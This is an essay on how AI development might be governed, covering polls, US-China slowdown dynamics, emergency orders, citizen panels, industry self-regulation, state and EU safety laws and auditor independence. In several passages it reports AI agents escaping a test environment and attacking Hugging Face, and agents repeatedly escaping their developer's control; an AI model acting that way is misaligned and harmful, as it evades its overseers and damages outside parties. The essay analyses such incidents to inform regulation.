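Americans tell pollsters they want more control over AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban, so the 91 per cent figure shows little about which law people want.

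Gallup asked a more informative question in spring 2025, because each answer involved a trade-off. It asked American adults whether the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop those capabilities "as quickly as possible", "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security". Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned that autumn, 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that policy, but its result is in line with Gallup's.

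Even Gallup's question did not describe the drawbacks of slowing down in terms that people would feel, such as a later cure for a relative's disease. Even if a majority wants to slow AI down, there may be no majority for any particular way of doing it. For example, if 80 per cent of voters want stricter control, but 30 per cent want a ban, 30 per cent want licences and 20 per cent want audits, all three policies would lose a straight vote.

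A poll has no legal force, but it can show legislators that they will not lose their seats for acting, and it can refute a company's claim that the public supports what it is doing. But a poll is a poor basis for permitting something irreversible. If 55 per cent of respondents approved of superintelligence in one month's poll, after heavy advertising by its developers, few signatories of the 2025 statement would accept that as "strong public buy-in". A referendum after a long campaign would be better evidence, but the United States has no national referendum, and people in other countries could not vote in one if it did.

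### Would a slowdown help rival countries?

Many opponents of a slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but argue that a country that slows down will give the advantage to one that doesn't. Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind.

How soon this would happen depends on the size of the lead and the severity of the slowdown. If a country is *L* months ahead and continues at a fraction *f* of its rival's speed, it stays ahead for

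*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

A country that is six months ahead and slows to half speed stays ahead for a year. If it stops, it stays ahead for six months. The American lead may be smaller than that. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. But Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

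The formula treats the rival's speed as fixed, which probably makes a slowdown look worse than it would be. Followers copy the leaders' published ideas and train on answers from the leaders' models, so they would also slow somewhat if the leaders did. The United States can also slow a rival by restricting chip exports. Neither would stop a determined rival, and a slowdown long enough to matter would need the rival's agreement.

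An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development is conceivable. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was far easier to make, since neither country wanted a machine to make the decision. Whether they would agree to more depends on what they fear. Each has a reason to race if advanced AI mainly gives power to whoever owns it, but if its owner may be unable to control it, winning the race brings no safety and each country gains when the other slows down. People who disagree about a slowdown often disagree about which of these is true.

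### What if a similar model is free to download?

A government can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall millions of copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a final order would last 90 days. If Raschka's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models is right, a downloadable model with similar abilities might appear at about the time the order ended.

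A three-month delay can still help if somebody uses the time. For example, when a new model can find security flaws, software companies can repair them before criminals get the same ability. A delay helps much less against dangers that can't be fixed quickly, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

This objection partly supports a different strategy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), agree that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will arrive more slowly, at a pace set mostly by how people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience could mean stronger computer security, better surveillance for epidemics, or courts that can handle a flood of AI-written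 claims.

These measures help no matter who builds the dangerous model or in which country, and most would be worth having anyway. They protect less well against sudden harm. A hospital may take five years to adopt an AI system, but a group of AI agents that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, can act before organisations adapt. A slowdown would also give institutions time to reform, so someone who accepts the argument for resilience could still favour limits on pace.

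### Slow laws and sudden orders

Congress has been slow to act. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) admits that Congress failed to regulate social media and is still failing.

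On the other side, the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks, though writing a bill is easier than passing one. A better reply is that a legislature has to act only once if it lets a regulator update the details, as the British Parliament did with embryo research. All three American proposals take this approach, but it means that appointed officials make the fast decisions and elected politicians review them afterwards.

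Those officials could abuse their power. A president might threaten to halt the models of a company that criticised the government, or excuse one that donated to a campaign the president favoured. The fear has some basis, since a federal judge found in March 2026 that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking out about military contracts.

But the government was already using much of this power without a clear law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few trusted partners at launch at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) asked the administration which laws it meant to rely on for such restrictions and which officials would make the decisions. Voters have little hope of holding anyone responsible for these decisions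 when even senators have to ask who makes them.

A statute could limit this power as well as grant it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required the Commerce Secretary to give written reasons for every order and send every order to Congress. A company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed both kinds of law without reconciling them, a president could use whichever agency was more willing to comply.

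The FRONTIER Act's safeguards had gaps. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new regulator without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. A provisional order followed by a final one could also last 135 days without renewal. Even an order that a court later overturned might ruin a company whose lead over its rivals is three to six months.

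One way to reduce the danger is to define the emergency narrowly, as Anthropic did in its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control. This would make it hard for an official to block a model out of revenge. It would also leave the public unable to stop a model for any other reason, which would benefit Anthropic because it sells models.

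### Public computers and public money

Everything so far concerns how fast AI develops. To influence what it is for, a government can pay for work that companies neglect.

Computing power is the obvious thing to provide, since most universities can't afford enough of it. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot scheme in January 2024 that gives researchers access to computers and AI models from federal agencies and companies. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. By the earlier calculation, it would need about a year and a half to do 10²⁶ operations, even if nobody else used it. Public computers on this scale can't match those of the leading companies, but they can support research that those companies have no reason to do.

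In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. The developers published the model, its training data and their methods. The training data includes text in more than 1,000 languages, among them Romansh, which has too few speakers to interest most companies. Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models, but outsiders can study every stage of its development, which they cannot do with those models.

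Governments can also promise to buy a product that does not yet exist. In the earlier example, the company needed an extra $240 million to make diagnosis for poor countries as profitable as advertising. Donors closed a similar gap when they committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers supplied them to many millions of children. But companies had nearly finished developing those vaccines when the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that such promises increase supply than that they redirect research.

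### Taxes that favour machines

In *Power and Progress* (2023) the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the US government already steers AI through taxes, and in the wrong direction. They say an American employer pays over 25 per cent tax on a worker's wages but less than 5 per cent on equipment or software.

If a worker would do a job for $100,000 and a software system could do it for $115,000, an employer who paid no tax on either would keep the worker. With a 25 per cent tax on labour and a 5 per cent tax on software, the worker costs $125,000 and the software $120,750, so the employer automates the job, even though this uses $15,000 more in real resources. The market for software that replaces people then grows, and according to the theory of directed technical change, developers build more of it.

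Acemoglu and Johnson would tax labour and capital more equally and subsidise technology that makes workers more productive, such as AI that helps a nurse or an electrician do harder tasks. They also want a tax on digital advertising, to make it less profitable to collect data and hold people's attention. Their main precedent is renewable energy, where subsidies and public pressure helped make solar and wind power, once expensive and little used, some of the cheapest sources of electricity.

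The comparison with solar power is encouraging, but AI would be harder to subsidise selectively. A solar panel is easy to recognise, while the same AI model may help one accountant and replace another, so officials would struggle to decide which software deserved a subsidy. Changing the tax rates avoids that problem because nobody has to classify software, but many economists would reply that taxing investment more heavily reduces growth and eventually wages. Congress sided with them in July 2025, when it permanently let businesses deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. That change probably influenced the direction of AI more than many bills written about AI, but hardly anyone debated it as AI policy.

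### Asking citizens how AI should behave

Citizens can also help decide how a particular AI system behaves. Anthropic tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The company trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then learns from an AI's judgements about which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic's staff had written the original constitution. The company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to test what would happen if the public wrote one.

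The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, sex, income and region, who had some familiarity with AI. The participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose rules and vote on each other's. Between them they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted people into two groups with different patterns of voting, and the researchers chose statements that did well in both. The score for a statement was essentially

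agreement in group 1 × agreement in group 2.

A rule with 70 per cent support in both groups scores 0.49. A rule with 99 per cent support in one group and 45 per cent in the other scores about 0.45, although its average support is higher. This method favours common ground over the wishes of a large, united group. It also leaves out whatever people disagree about most. For instance, the groups split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the constitution did not settle that question.

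Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries left a public list of 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public list put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, and its political opinions were similar to the other model's.

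The experiment shows that a company can turn public input into a working model without making it less useful, but it had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights. The participants had no power to require more, and nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build stronger models.

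OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers from its models. It compared their rankings with its own rules for how the models should behave, changed the rules where it found the disagreements persuasive, and rejected or postponed other changes. In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants answered a survey, read balanced briefings, discussed chatbots in small online groups, questioned experts and then took the survey again. This method produces better-informed opinions than an ordinary poll, but Meta did not commit to following them.

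Governments have also held public panels on AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, it chose 60 residents from a randomly drawn pool to discuss AI over three weekends. They presented their recommendations that spring, too late to influence the AI Act, the main European law on the subject, which EU negotiators had agreed on the previous December.

Taiwan consulted its citizens before it settled its policy on online fraud. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers about the problem, which included advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. It selected 447 volunteers who together resembled the population, and they discussed remedies in video groups of about ten. They largely supported making platforms responsible for checking who pays for an advertisement. In July the legislature passed a law that requires large platforms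 to verify advertisers and can make them liable for victims' losses. Fraud was already unpopular, so Taiwan might have passed a similar law without the panel. But the panel addressed a specific question, and the legislature had the power to bind the companies.

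## Can industry rules work under public supervision?

Legislatures can bind companies, but they often know too little to write technical rules for them. Under supervised self-regulation, industry writes much of the technical detail while public authorities remain in charge.

### Rules that firms write and the state enforces

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite described one way to supervise industry rules, which they called enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes rules to fit its own operations and submits them to a public agency, which can approve them or send them back. The firm runs its own compliance team, which must tell the agency if managers overrule it. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. If a firm won't write adequate rules, the state imposes stricter ones.

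In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, the agency starts with persuasion. If the firm resists, the agency moves on to warnings and fines, and can finally prosecute the firm or withdraw its licence. They wanted regulators to begin gently because firms that expect punishment for honest mistakes learn to hide them. But they thought persuasion would work only if firms knew that the agency could impose severe penalties.

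Suppose an AI developer would gain $50 million by skipping a test that its own rules require. A fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the regulator caught every breach. A suspension that cost it $1 billion would deter it if the chance of getting caught was above 5 per cent.

An agency could not study a separate rulebook for every restaurant, but it could probably manage one for each of a dozen AI developers. Gradual escalation is a more serious difficulty, because it works only if a firm's early offences are small. A regulator can't begin with a warning letter if the first breach helps somebody start an epidemic.

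### How American brokers regulate one another

American finance has used a collective version of this system since 1934. Thomas (2026) explains how it works today in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that they must join to trade securities. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.

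FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers, subject to the SEC's approval. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes go out for public comment first and often take a few months. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them permanently. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

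A chemical company that disliked Responsible Care could stay outside it, but a broker that leaves FINRA has to stop trading. Brokers therefore can't free-ride in the easiest way, which is to stay outside the scheme.

Public supervision of the securities industry's self-regulation has not prevented scandals. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC later censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police the dealers, and required more public representatives on its board. Bernard Madoff, a former Nasdaq chairman whose brokerage was a FINRA member, ran an enormous fraud until 2008. Direct regulation did no better in that case, since the SEC also missed the fraud despite several detailed warnings.

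American courts also limit the power of private bodies. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI equivalent would probably have to wait for its supervisor's review before imposing its heaviest penalty.

### A dozen members instead of 3,000

Thomas, a Harvard law student who has held executive roles at technology start-ups, wants Congress to create a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA. Companies above certain thresholds, perhaps for computing power, revenue and research spending, would have to join. The Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading developers already belong, would write the rules, and a new federal agency would have the final say. The forum could demand tests before a model's release and suspend any model that skipped them. Because Congress would have authorised the arrangement,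 rivals could agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law.

Such a body would have perhaps a dozen members. Thomas thinks this would make supervision easier, because an agency can watch twelve developers closely, whereas a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers. The nuclear utilities' institute is evidence for this view, since it also has few members and inspects them intensively.

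However, each of the twelve would be far more powerful than a typical broker. If FINRA closes a small brokerage, the customers move their accounts and few other people notice. Suspending a leading developer's main model could disrupt thousands of businesses, and the developer could ask politicians it had helped elect to intervene. The members would therefore have less reason to believe the body would use its heaviest penalties.

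The members would also have more influence inside the organisation. Thomas would give each of the twelve a board seat, so independent directors would need thirteen seats to outvote them. The average FINRA member pays about one three-thousandth of the budget. If the twelve members split the budget equally, each would pay a twelfth of the cost of the staff who inspect it.

A small group can also agree more easily on rules that suit its members. Thomas argues that the cost of compliance would not keep newcomers out, because a frontier model already costs billions. That is probably true of paperwork, but a long compulsory testing period could hurt a start-up that needs to release its first model before its money runs out. Thomas recommends strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The agency's willingness to intervene matters most, because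 with so few members, the agency may be the only body strong enough to resist them.

### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes several private regulators instead of one. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one regulator, but could choose which one and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that they would not compete on how fully they meet the public's goals, which the government would have to enforce.

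Licensing private regulators could work well for harms that are common enough to count. If one regulator's clients have twice as many accidents as everyone else's, the government can withdraw that regulator's licence. But until the first catastrophe happens, the government can't use records of catastrophes to tell a careful regulator from a careless one. Thomas objects that the government would need its own tests to check whether the private regulators' results were valid, so it would end up repeating much of their work.

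*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system of private regulation that rewards companies for joining. A developer that met a private regulator's standards and passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of fraud committed by phone.

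The government could try to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator by revoking the licences of negligent regulators. Every company that a negligent regulator had certified would then lose its protection, so each developer would have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But if the three largest developers shared one regulator, the government might hesitate to punish all three for one company's failure.

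The shield could also leave victims without compensation, because someone harmed by a criminal who used a certified model could often sue only the criminal, who might have no money. The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which a telephone company can't do with a phone line. Ball would still hold developers liable for what their models do during internal use, such as escaping a test environment and defrauding people. The shield would therefore not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

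California considered a weaker shield in SB 813, whose drafts appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the original version, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, but legislators removed this clause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

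Victims keep their full right to sue under this version, but developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, reports with approval that a bill in Ohio would restore the presumption of reasonable care. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. He and Hadfield argue that companies have technical knowledge that governments lack, but that only a government can legitimately decide which risks a society should accept.

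### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Three American states and the European Union have made safety frameworks a legal matter.

| | In force | Outside checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
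| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Outside testing of the riskiest models, with exceptions | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (National Law Review). Only the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

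The New York and Illinois laws follow the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois was the first state to add a mandatory annual audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

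These laws resemble enforced self-regulation without the step in which an agency approves the rules. A company can comply by promising little, and even the Illinois auditors will check the company against its own standards. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change. Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

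Enforcement has been weak so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026). They disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with strong hacking abilities, or only for one that could also work by itself for long periods. A clearer framework would have been easier to enforce, but OpenAI wrote the framework itself and would also have to pay any fine for breaking it.

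The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a larger gap in SB 53. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

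California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the allegation is true, an official with the power to demand answers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

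The European Union's AI Act goes further by placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in 2025 that sets out one way to fulfil these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can question them.

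A developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But the European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly it will use them.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making the three states' approach national law. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, hire outside auditors every year and protect whistleblowers. CAISI, the federal testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release.

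CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies that disliked scrutiny would therefore benefit from keeping CAISI short of money.

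This fits awkwardly with OpenAI's statement in the same document that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI. The blueprint gives no public body the power to slow AI down. In its defence, OpenAI wants CAISI to measure how fast AI is improving itself, and Congress could use that information to pass stricter laws later. CAISI is also too small now to judge every release, and a premature veto could hold back harmless models for months. But OpenAI did not propose even a veto that would begin once CAISI was ready.

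Unlike the revised FRONTIER Act, the blueprint also calls for federal pre-emption of state laws on the same risks. A fair argument for this is that a model trained in one state is available in all of them, and fifty different rulebooks would waste effort. For now, though, the three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them should cost little more than complying with one.

The blueprint's proposed duty to report incidents covered only "deployed models", so it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face the next month during a test. OpenAI noticed an equivalent gap in California's law and asked the state to close it. If Congress had already enacted the blueprint, its pre-emption of state law would have prevented California from closing the gap.

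### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Most of these schemes rely on external audits, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

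The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' honesty, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the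 worst polluters cut the most.

This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt an audit, but the researchers introduced several changes together, so it's unclear which mattered most. Unlike Responsible Care's certifiers, Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against a legal limit and reported to a regulator that could close a factory, which may help explain why their work had more effect.

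AI law does not reflect this lesson. Under both Illinois law and the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors. SB 813 lets an auditor accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

Auditors can also depend on developers for access to their models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Its findings embarrassed OpenAI, so there is no sign that the free access softened the report, but a smaller auditor might worry about losing such access. A levy on all developers could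 pay for auditors and their computing, and a public body could assign the auditors.

### Boeing's inspectors

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on companies to inspect their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check aircraft designs on its behalf, because it can't employ enough engineers to do all the checks itself.

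Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but left it dependent on a single sensor at a time. Important FAA officials did not learn about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

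A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about safety problems and failed to tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. Boeing paid their salaries and wanted the aircraft certified quickly, without a requirement that airlines give pilots expensive simulator training.

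The case also complicates the pattern from the chemical industry, where companies did better at preventing the accidents that cost them money. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, yet the risk of such a loss did not make it careful enough. A delay would have been certain and immediate, while managers could tell themselves that an accident was unlikely.

American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the 737 MAX crashes under the same system of delegation, so delegation did not always fail. It failed when the FAA no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing's employees were leaving out. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and barred companies from interfering with their work. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would not have the divided loyalty that Boeing's employees had, because they would not work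 for the companies they assess.

### One dangerous model under four regimes

Suppose a developer finds that its finished model gives beginners serious help in making a biological weapon. The safety team wants three months to build better filters. A rival plans to release a similar model next month, and the developer's chief executive expects a delay to cost $500 million.

Under a voluntary agreement like the White House accord, if a company's internal team objects to releasing a model, a board committee hears its concerns. If the directors side with the chief executive, the company can release the model the next day. It risks damage to its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit if somebody dies, but it faces no penalty for breaking the accord.

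Under a publication law like SB 53, the outcome depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If it promised to have working filters before release and releases without them, it faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of what the delay would cost. If the framework makes an exception for a race with a careless rival, the release may be legal. The law protects an employee who reports the danger to the state, but it only allows the attorney general to sue after the release, not to block it.

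Under Thomas's scheme, an agency supervises an industry body. The model's score on a biological test crosses a threshold, so the company has to run further tests. It fails them and cannot release the model until it has fixed the filters. If it releases the model anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency can step in if the body does nothing. The rival has to pass the same tests, so the delay probably costs much less than $500 million. The weak point is the threshold, which the company helped to set. If the members had agreed on a high one, the model might never have reached it.

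Under an approval law like the MONITOR Act, the company must apply for permission and wait for an answer. The government refuses until the filters work, regardless of what the company's framework or its rivals allow. But harmless models also need approval, including one that might help doctors, and an understaffed agency may take months over each. The law also gives the chief executive a strong reason to lobby the officials who decide.

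If the model escapes during testing, before the company has asked for permission to release it, the approval law does not yet apply. The accord includes a promise to prevent such escapes but no penalty for breaking it. SB 53 did not require a report when an escape like this happened in July 2026. The industry body could have set rules for the test itself, but only if its members had voted for them or its supervisor had insisted.
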